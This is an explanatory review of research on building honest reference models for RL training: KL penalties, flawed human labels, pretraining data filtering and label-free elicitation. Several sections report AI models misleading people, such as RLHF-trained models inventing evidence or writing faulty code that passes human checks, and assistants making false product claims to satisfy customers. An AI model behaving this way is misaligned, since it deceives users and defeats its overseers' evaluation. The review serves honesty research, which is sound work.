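# Building honest reference models without human honesty labels: pretraining data and unsupervised elicitation

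## What is an honest reference model, and why avoid human labels?

A reference model is a fixed language model that developers use while they train another model with rewards. Training penalizes that other model for drifting away from the reference model, so it keeps many of the reference model's behaviours, good and bad. If the reference model sometimes lies, the penalty makes the lying harder to train away. An honest reference model reports what it believes. Developers could try to build one by paying people to label answers as honest or dishonest and then training on the labels, but people often mistake a convincing answer for an honest one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to avoid human labels, either by choosing the text that a model learns from or by using the consistency of a model's own judgements to find out what it believes.

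### From base model to reference model

In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text a user gives it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. First, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. Second, they sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and use those preferences to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. Third, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers.

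The last step changes one model, called the policy, and keeps the reference model fixed. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference is usually the fine-tuned model from the first step, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes it as often, though not necessarily, the base model. The choice matters for honesty because a fine-tuned reference has already learned from answers that people wrote or approved, whereas a base model has learned only from its pretraining text.

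Without an anchor, a policy that maximises reward tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring outputs, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. It can also move into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy π then maximises

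$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference would rarely give.

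This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a divergence cannot be negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

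### How much does a more honest reference help?

Suppose a model can answer a question only honestly or with a lie, and the lie earns 3β more reward. The formula multiplies the odds of lying by exp(3), which is about 20. If the reference lies 1% of the time, its odds of lying are 1 to 99, so the optimal policy's odds are about 20 to 99, and it lies about 17% of the time. If the reference lies 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy lies about 2% of the time. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

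| Reference lies | Policy lies, advantage 3β | Policy lies, advantage 6β | Policy lies, advantage 10β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 69% |

A more honest reference model helps, but a large enough reward for lying overcomes it. Each tenfold cut in the reference's rate of lying offsets only about 2.3β of extra reward (β times the natural logarithm of ten). Developers can also cancel this benefit by lowering β, even if they leave the reward unchanged. If lying earns 3β more reward than honesty, halving β makes that same advantage equal to six times the new β. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers among those to which the reference gives any chance.

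A reference model rules out lies only if it gives them a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every string some probability. A reference that learns by imitation has a further weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares a penalty for departing from a trusted person's actual behaviour with a penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate that person. The second is weaker because it discourages only what the imitator has learned that the person would never do. A reference trained on honest people's writing would therefore still give some probability to lies wherever that writing didn't show that its authors would never tell them.

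The formula describes the policy that training would reach at its optimum, but training often stops sooner. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Some developers of reasoning models omit the penalty. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty mainly serves to keep a policy where a learned reward model is reliable, and that dropping it saves memory and computation. Without the penalty, the starting model still affects which answers the policy samples early on, but nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards it.

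### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the model's own best guess about them. Their running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from instrument readings. If its wind gauge has jammed at zero and the model has no sign of the fault, its report of calm air during a gale is honest but untruthful. A model that believes a medicine is dangerous but tells a user it is safe is dishonest, even if the medicine happens to be safe and the answer is therefore truthful.

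Calibration concerns stated confidence. A weather model is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration guarantees neither of the other two properties. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a model could output "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, even if it had computed a much sharper forecast that it didn't report.

Honesty is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on belief, and nobody can read a model's beliefs directly. In practice, a belief is whatever a model's internal state or stable behaviour treats as true, as far as researchers can measure it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated belief from the probability a model gives each option in a multiple-choice question, then compared the estimate with what the model told a customer in a simulated shop. When Llama-3-8b had no information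 about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF aimed at user satisfaction and 84.5% after. When it had information that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's estimated beliefs did not worsen to a similar extent, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. A multiple-choice answer is also an output, so it may be an imperfect guide to belief, but the gap between those answers and what the model told customers is large.

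The jump from 20.9% to 84.5% is also a useful check on the worked example. It multiplies the odds of a false claim by about 21, which would correspond to a reward advantage of about 3β if the training had used a KL penalty and reached its optimum.

A base model is not honest by default either. It has learned to predict what some speaker would write next, and speakers differ in their beliefs and sincerity. If a text opens as an advertisement, a good prediction continues the advertisement, regardless of what the model's internal state implies about the product. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to be aware of the misconception but not to assert it half of the time, which accurate prediction of human text can lead it to do.

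### Why human honesty labels fall short

People asked to label answers as honest see only the answer, not the belief behind it, so in practice they judge whether the answer looks true. They often disagree even about that. Korbak and colleagues collected figures from earlier RLHF projects, in which pairs of labellers agreed 68% to 72% of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 63% to 77% of the time. People also disagree about deception. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had pairs of people check an automatic scorer's findings of persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents, and the pairs agreed on 437 of 595 questions. Liang and colleagues found agreement barely above chance when they asked people to spot misleading but literally true statements, empty rhetoric and similar faults.

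Experts make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck the benchmark. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Another 1,143 needed a correction to the question, the answer or the worked solution, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining 689. Faulty answer keys also distort measures of calibration. On the items whose question or answer the reviewers corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. A model trained on the original key would have learned to give up some correct answers.

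More labels can average out random errors, but errors that favour persuasive answers are worse because training reinforces the answers that exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems for which they had the right answers. Evaluators had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. After RLHF, they approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although correctness hardly improved. With a reward model based on general user preferences, they accepted 70.2% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 46.7% before RLHF. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tend to run. These were 7-billion-parameter models and hurried evaluators,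 so the exact figures may not carry over to a careful labelling project with today's models, but rewarding human approval still creates an incentive to produce persuasive answers, even when they are wrong.

More recent work supports this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 claims by AI models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users treated a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred models that flattered them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that the errors remaining after training on human feedback will resemble those that people do not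 spot.

Labellers also face questions they cannot check at all. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people a mix of tasks in knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception detection. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time and majorities 49.9%, against 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the items. On deception, people did about as well as the model on one of the three datasets (50 correct out of 60, against 49) and worse on the other two. The participants were not specialists, but models have improved a great deal since, and the gap has probably widened. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found a similar gap on a narrower task. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, their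 annotators were right 60% of the time and a language model 80%. Labels from those annotators would have taught the model to do worse than it could.

People do not reliably notice when they have reached this limit. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents as they wrote code. The participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, though their success at catching defects varied widely. So keeping only the labels people feel sure about may not remove the wrong ones.

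Friedl and colleagues show that when the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess and the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn, the highest-scoring policy repeats those mistakes. They prove that every fully capable model trained this way ends up simulating the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. They also prove that this can happen even when the feedback is flawless during training.

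These mistakes can affect both the reference model and the later reward if the same kind of human judgement shapes both. The reward model will then tend to reward lies on the same questions where labellers passed lies while the developers built the reference. A reference might lie 0.1% of the time on questions that people can check and 10% of the time on those they cannot. With the same advantage of 3β, the policy would lie on 69% of the second group. An average rate of lying would hide this concentration of lies, which is the main reason to look for a source of honesty whose errors differ from those of the people who supply the reward.

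### Two ways to do without the labels

One alternative is to change the pretraining data. Developers can filter out documents written to deceive, or keep them and tag them with a label that the model sees, so that it learns to associate deception with the label. They can also rewrite a document so that it records who claimed something instead of asserting the claim as fact. All three methods affect the probabilities that later become π_ref, before any reward is applied. They still need some signal of which text is true or sincere. If that signal comes from a classifier trained on human judgements of honesty, the method still depends on human labels. However, those labels are used to sort documents instead of grading the model's own answers, so the model has less opportunity to learn how to please the graders.

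The other alternative, label-free elicitation, tries to find out what an already pretrained model believes. It relies on true statements being consistent with one another. For example, "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to the same question, so a method can search the model's internal activations for a feature that separates the two answers. Another label-free method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels that best predict one another according to the model. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compare several label-free methods with methods that train on easy, checkable questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. Developers could fine-tune a model on the answers that a label-free method picks out and use the result as the reference.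 However, the opinions of a single political party may also be consistent, so a method that looks only for consistency could pick out those opinions instead of the truth.

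## What does ordinary pretraining teach a model about truth?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether the text is right or wrong. Models still learn a lot of accurate information, because facts affect what people write. They also learn which falsehoods people repeat and what sort of person repeats them. A reference model inherits all of this, so its honesty depends partly on which parts it uses to answer a question.

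### Learning facts and learning speakers

Suppose ten web pages give the year a bridge opened. Six give the correct year, and the other four each give a different wrong year. A model that merely copies these frequencies assigns 60% to the correct year and 10% to each wrong one. The correct year is far ahead because pages that make independent mistakes rarely agree on the same wrong answer. If six of the pages had copied the same wrong year from one another, the model would assign 60% to that year instead.

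Learning a fact also helps a model predict text that never states it. If a model has learned that a town is on the coast, it can better predict the town's restaurant menus and weather reports, whoever wrote them. Learning one author's mistake about the town usually helps it predict only that author's text.

A model can do better still by working out who is writing. Its prediction then amounts to a weighted average over kinds of speaker, s:

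$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{text})=\sum_{s}P(s\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{answer}\mid s,\text{text})$$

An unfinished page might have a 90% chance of coming from a medical reference work and a 10% chance of coming from a seller of herbal cures. The reference work would call a certain herb effective 5% of the time, and the seller 95% of the time. The model should then give "effective" a probability of 14%. If the page opens with a sales slogan that raises the seller's probability to 90%, the figure rises to 86%, although the slogan adds no information about the herb.

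Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group truthful speakers into a "persona" based on features they share, such as a formal style. To test this, they invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, and trained a small transformer only on equations attributed to several named speakers. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. When some speakers were truthful about every operator, the model predicted that a truthful speaker would also be truthful on an operator it had never seen that speaker use. This pattern was not clear when each speaker was truthful about only some operators.

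Joshi and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recover both the true and the false answer just before the model responded. Whoever was speaking, the probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%. They were much less accurate on the answers to unrelated operations. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that matched the speaker.

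Evidence from a real language model is less clear. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same set, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers cut it to 7%. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to deny things. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

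If the persona account is roughly right, a base model often has the true answer available, and the difficulty is getting the model to imitate someone who would give that answer. One way to do this is conditional training, which means tagging the pretraining documents and then prompting the model with a chosen tag.

### Does training favour truth beyond counting?

In the bridge example, the correct year wins only because more pages give it. Does training also favour correct answers that are no more common than wrong ones? Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. The measure was the share of probability that went to the correct solution, out of all the solutions the generator could have produced:

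$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this corpus. On a more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87% of the time. Most of that apparent preference arises because the model spreads its remaining probability over many possible errors, so each error gets only a small share.

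The preference for correct solutions disappeared when the errors followed one consistent false rule. The model then preferred the correct solution in 44% to 49% of pairs, slightly under half mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Models of up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference against a consistent false rule. With one false rule of a different design, the model did prefer the correct solution, in 56% of pairs, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

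Compression is a natural explanation, because one true rule takes less capacity to store than thousands of unrelated errors. Krestnikov began with that hypothesis but stopped presenting it as a measured mechanism after two experiments designed to confirm it were found to measure something else. The behaviour itself still shows that pretraining gives some protection against scattered mistakes, but much less against a false story repeated in the same way across many documents, which is the usual form of organised deception.

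### What sounds true and what is true

A model might also learn to recognise plausible statements instead of true ones. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this on OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The prompt began with obviously true or false claims and their correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled "False". The model then had to label true claims that sound implausible, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions that sound plausible, such as the claim that frogs are reptiles.

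In both families, performance rose and fell abruptly between checkpoints, so a model would judge by truth at one point in pretraining and by plausibility soon afterwards. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping, and they found it on other tests too. In one test, the answers to a series of sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on until a final sum breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model answered 81% of these final sums correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

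A model may score low on the truth test because it judged whether statements sound true instead of whether they are true, as the labelled examples fit both rules equally well. A low score therefore does not mean that the model has forgotten the facts or is lying. The same ambiguity affects methods that search a model for its beliefs, since plausibility may stand out more than truth.

After training on the same number of tokens, large models followed the deeper rule more often than small ones, which sometimes stayed with the shallow pattern throughout. But large models use more computation per token, and when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal total computation, the large ones showed no advantage. Even large models kept switching on harder tasks.

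Wen and colleagues considered several ways in which the swings could be an illusion:

- The models might have been unstable on every task. On ten ordinary datasets, though, accuracy stayed steady across the same checkpoints.
- A small change in probability can flip an answer from right to wrong and exaggerate a trend. The swings remained when the researchers measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers.
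- Each training step might have jolted the model. A single extra step hardly changed its answers, even at a high learning rate.
- Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints might have smoothed the swings away. Merging five of them reduced the swings on the number-pattern tests but did not remove them.

These checks make ordinary noise an unlikely explanation, but the cause is less certain. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data selected to favour either the general or the shallow solution to the sums. Performance settled towards whichever solution the data favoured, but kept fluctuating when the data was chosen at random. They did not try this with the truth test.

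### Why the choice of checkpoint matters

Developers usually build on the last checkpoint. To test this practice, Wen and colleagues took two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same post-training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% and the later one 21% on robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint also beat those from the end of pretraining and the end of midtraining, a late stage that uses a smaller, selected mix of documents.

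Neither test measures honesty directly, but the differences persisted after post-training, so a tendency to judge by plausibility might persist too. A developer who uses the last checkpoint by default could get a reference model that tracks truth less well than one saved a few weeks earlier. The tests are easy to run because they need only prompts.

No single test would be enough, however, because a checkpoint that does well on one dataset often does badly on another. Even on two film-review datasets with flipped labels, scores correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints. Fine-tuning can also affect checkpoints differently. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. Developers would therefore need to test the finished reference as well as the checkpoint it was built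 from.

### Learning which sources to believe

Two older experiments tested whether a model can learn from its training data that one source deserves more weight than another. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases and added definitions that linked aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags.

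In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other tag never did. If a definition with the first tag said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. It then answered questions about those aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and nothing in the second stage rewarded it. It became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters.

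Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested a new, third tag. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this tag than on those with the reliable one. The evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag is therefore stronger than the evidence that it learned to favor the reliable one. In another variant, where the tags were right about reliability only 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true ones with the unreliable tag. A model can evidently learn the occasional errors of a mostly accurate source.

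In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with the base model GPT-3-175B. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no named source. These agreed with TechNews at a set rate and with BusinessNews the rest of the time. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

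| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model's answers matched it in 92% of cases, which is closer to always following the more reliable source than to dividing answers in proportion to each source's accuracy. This test only required the model to recall a description, though, and when Berglund and colleagues tested whether models would behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

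In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data, and neither model could check anything against the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility in the same way if enough other text appears to support them. That fits Krestnikov's finding that training does little to remove a consistent falsehood.

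### Weighing a source in the prompt

These results might suggest that a pretrained model will discount an unreliable source when a user mentions one. Studies from 2026 show that it often doesn't. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions along with a hint about the answer. In one experiment, the prompt attributed the hint to a predictor with a stated accuracy r that otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

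$$\Delta=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A hint from a predictor with 25% accuracy, the same as pure guessing, should have no effect, and a hint from a less accurate predictor should make the suggested answer less likely. If the predictor is never right, the suggested answer must be wrong. Yet when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at 0%, Qwen 3.5-2B chose the suggested answer 79% of the time, up from 49% with no hint, and Gemma 4-E2B went from 49% to 73%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

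The models also moved slightly towards hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", enough to raise a 50% chance to about 61%. Explicit warnings not to trust a quoted passage weakened its influence without removing it. The models did follow plainer instructions, moving away from an answer when a professor said it was not the right one.

Larger models vary more. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and told it that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. They turned off extended reasoning where they could. A bare claim that a subject expert had chosen the wrong option made the models switch to it in 41.1% of cases, against 12.5% for a claim that most people had chosen it. The researchers also varied the source's stated accuracy:

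| Model | Switched, source 20% accurate | Switched, source 50% accurate | Switched, source 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude followed the weaker sources much less often than the strong one. Qwen did not, and GPT-5.4 barely responded to the stated accuracy. Switching can be reasonable when a model is unsure of its answer and the source is right 90% of the time, but it is harder to justify Qwen switching 27% of the time for a source that is usually wrong. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often models would switch to the same wrong option by chance, so the smallest figures may be noise.

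Learning about sources in training and weighing them in a prompt are different abilities. In training, the model sees many examples from a source, and their reliability affects how strongly it absorbs the source's later statements. In a prompt, the model must adjust a single answer based on a description of a source it may never have seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some direct evidence for the distinction. In their standard setup, while the model answered questions about an alias, a probe of its activations could not detect which tag had introduced that alias. The model had apparently discounted the unreliable source when it absorbed the definition, and did not retrieve the source when it answered. A reference model could therefore hold mostly accurate beliefs and still repeat a falsehood that a user attributes to an expert.

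Post-training may account for some of this deference, if it rewards agreement with hints. Guo and colleagues rewarded a small artificial model equally for agreeing with an informative source and a worthless one, and it learned to follow both. They could not establish that the same thing had happened in the real models because they had no access to those models' training checkpoints. Developers with the checkpoints could test this by giving the same hints to the base model and the finished assistant. If only the assistant defers, that would be a reason to take the reference model from an earlier stage of training.

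## Can deceptive text be found and filtered out?

Pretraining does little to remove a falsehood that many documents repeat in the same way, so a developer who wants an honest reference model might delete deceptive documents before training. Filtering works fairly well against dangerous technical knowledge. Deceptive text is harder to find because whether it is deceptive depends on what its author believed. A model trained without deceptive text might also still learn to lie.

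### How a filter works

A typical filtering project has six steps:

1. Define the target, in enough detail that two readers would usually agree on whether a document falls under it.
2. Label a sample of documents, by hand or with a language model.
3. Train a classifier on the sample, so that it gives high scores to documents that resemble the target.
4. Score every document in the corpus.
5. Set a threshold and delete every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the target but also deletes more harmless text.
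6. Train a new model from scratch on what is left.

The last step is expensive, but cheaper fixes have not lasted. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can undo existing methods for suppressing knowledge a model has already learned.

Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, of which 1% are deceptive. A classifier catches 90% of the deceptive documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Filtering out the flagged documents deletes 9,000 deceptive documents and 49,500 others, and leaves 1,000 deceptive ones. Only about 15% of the deleted documents were deceptive, even though the classifier is right about 95% of the time, because non-deceptive documents outnumber deceptive ones by 99 to 1.

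The filter reduces the share of deceptive documents from 1% to 0.11%. If the reference model's rate of lying fell in the same proportion, the filter would offset about 2.2β of extra reward for lying, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. However, the rate of lying need not follow the share of deceptive text.

### Why deception is a hard target

Fact-checking cannot settle whether a text is deceptive, because the same sentence can be a lie from one author and an honest mistake from another. A seller who writes "this supplement cures migraines" may know that it does nothing, while a customer who writes it may believe it.

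Labelling deceptive text is difficult because people are poor at spotting lies. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which combined several collections of deceptive text, therefore recommends getting labels from the writers themselves or from outside knowledge that a certain kind of content is deceptive. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) took the first approach in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*. They asked people to argue for a given statement and report whether they believed it, and counted an argument as deceptive if it went against the writer's own belief. In later rounds, they asked about belief both before and after the writing, in case writing the argument had changed the person's view.

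Classifiers that did well on older collections scored close to chance on these arguments, in both German and English. Word-level cues that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns, were almost uncorrelated with the labels. Large language models labeled most of the arguments truthful, and bigger models did no better. In their explanations, the models often cited factual correctness or personal opinions as signs of sincerity. However, people arguing on request have little at stake, and lies may be easier to detect when the stakes are high.

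Results across the wider field are better, but not good enough for filtering. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 classifiers and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when half of the texts were deceptive. If a classifier is equally accurate on deceptive and other documents, the earlier calculation changes as follows:

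| Per million documents | Classifier in the example | Classifier with 74.4% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive documents deleted | 9,000 | 7,440 |
| Other documents deleted | 49,500 | 253,440 |
| Deceptive documents left | 1,000 | 2,560 |
| Deceptive share afterwards | 0.11% | 0.35% |

The less accurate classifier deletes a quarter of the corpus and leaves more than twice as many deceptive documents.

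Even 74.4% may be too optimistic for web text. Accuracy fell by up to 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset from the training one, which they did for fewer than a quarter of the classifiers. Only 12% of the reports used verifiable labels. The most reused collections pair genuine TripAdvisor reviews with fake ones researchers commissioned from online workers, so a classifier can score well by learning to tell the two sources apart.

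An older paper, *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection* (Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali, 2021), appears to contradict this because it reported 93% accuracy across several domains. But those domains include fake news, Twitter rumours and spam emails, which a classifier may recognise by topic or format without any evidence of what the author believed. A developer could still use such a classifier to remove most spam, but it would be less useful for detecting a plausible but false product claim or a misleading company report.

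Loconte and colleagues finished their literature search in March 2025, so newer language models may do better than these figures suggest. A strong model might notice that an author said the opposite elsewhere, or know that a court later convicted a company of fraud. But even a better model cannot detect an author's disbelief if it left no trace in the text or anywhere else.

Deceptive text is also hard to define. A fake review is written to deceive its reader. A crime novel in which the murderer gives the police a false alibi depicts a lie, but the novelist is not trying to deceive anyone. A court judgment that explains how a fraud worked analyses a lie and is usually accurate. A developer may want to delete only the fake review, especially since a model that has never read about deception may be worse at recognising it. A keyword filter would do almost the opposite, because words such as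 "fraud" and "lied" are common in judgments and crime novels, while people who write fake reviews have every reason to avoid them.

Deception is also hard to identify in conversations with AI models, because it is unclear what a model believes or intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be producing a trained response, and a model playing a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier statements may be honest.

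### What filtering did for dangerous knowledge

Dangerous technical knowledge is an easier target because an expert can recognise it by reading the document, whatever the author believed. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025). They had no labelled documents, so they asked language models to answer both harmless and dangerous science questions, and used the answers to test six kinds of classifier.

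The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written set of rules, had an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of targets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. Filtering cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. They describe the models only as medium-sized and do not give the share of documents they deleted.

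They also tried using the higher-scoring classifier as a second check on what the small one had flagged, but this slightly raised dangerous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the classifier test. A deception filter would face the same risk, and its failure would be harder to notice. Chen, Tucker and colleagues could read samples of the flagged documents and confirm that they were dangerous, but reading a document often doesn't reveal whether its author was sincere.

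O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect with a cruder filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and tried to filter out biological knowledge relevant to weapons. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The "strong" version deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" version did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining a classifier rechecked the flagged documents, and the filter deleted only 4.96% of all midtraining documents.

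| Score | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, answers scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both sets of biothreat questions. The second row is probably the better measure of knowledge, because a model that sees all the options together can sometimes work out the answer from their wording. On that measure, the filtered models scored close to 25%. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text.

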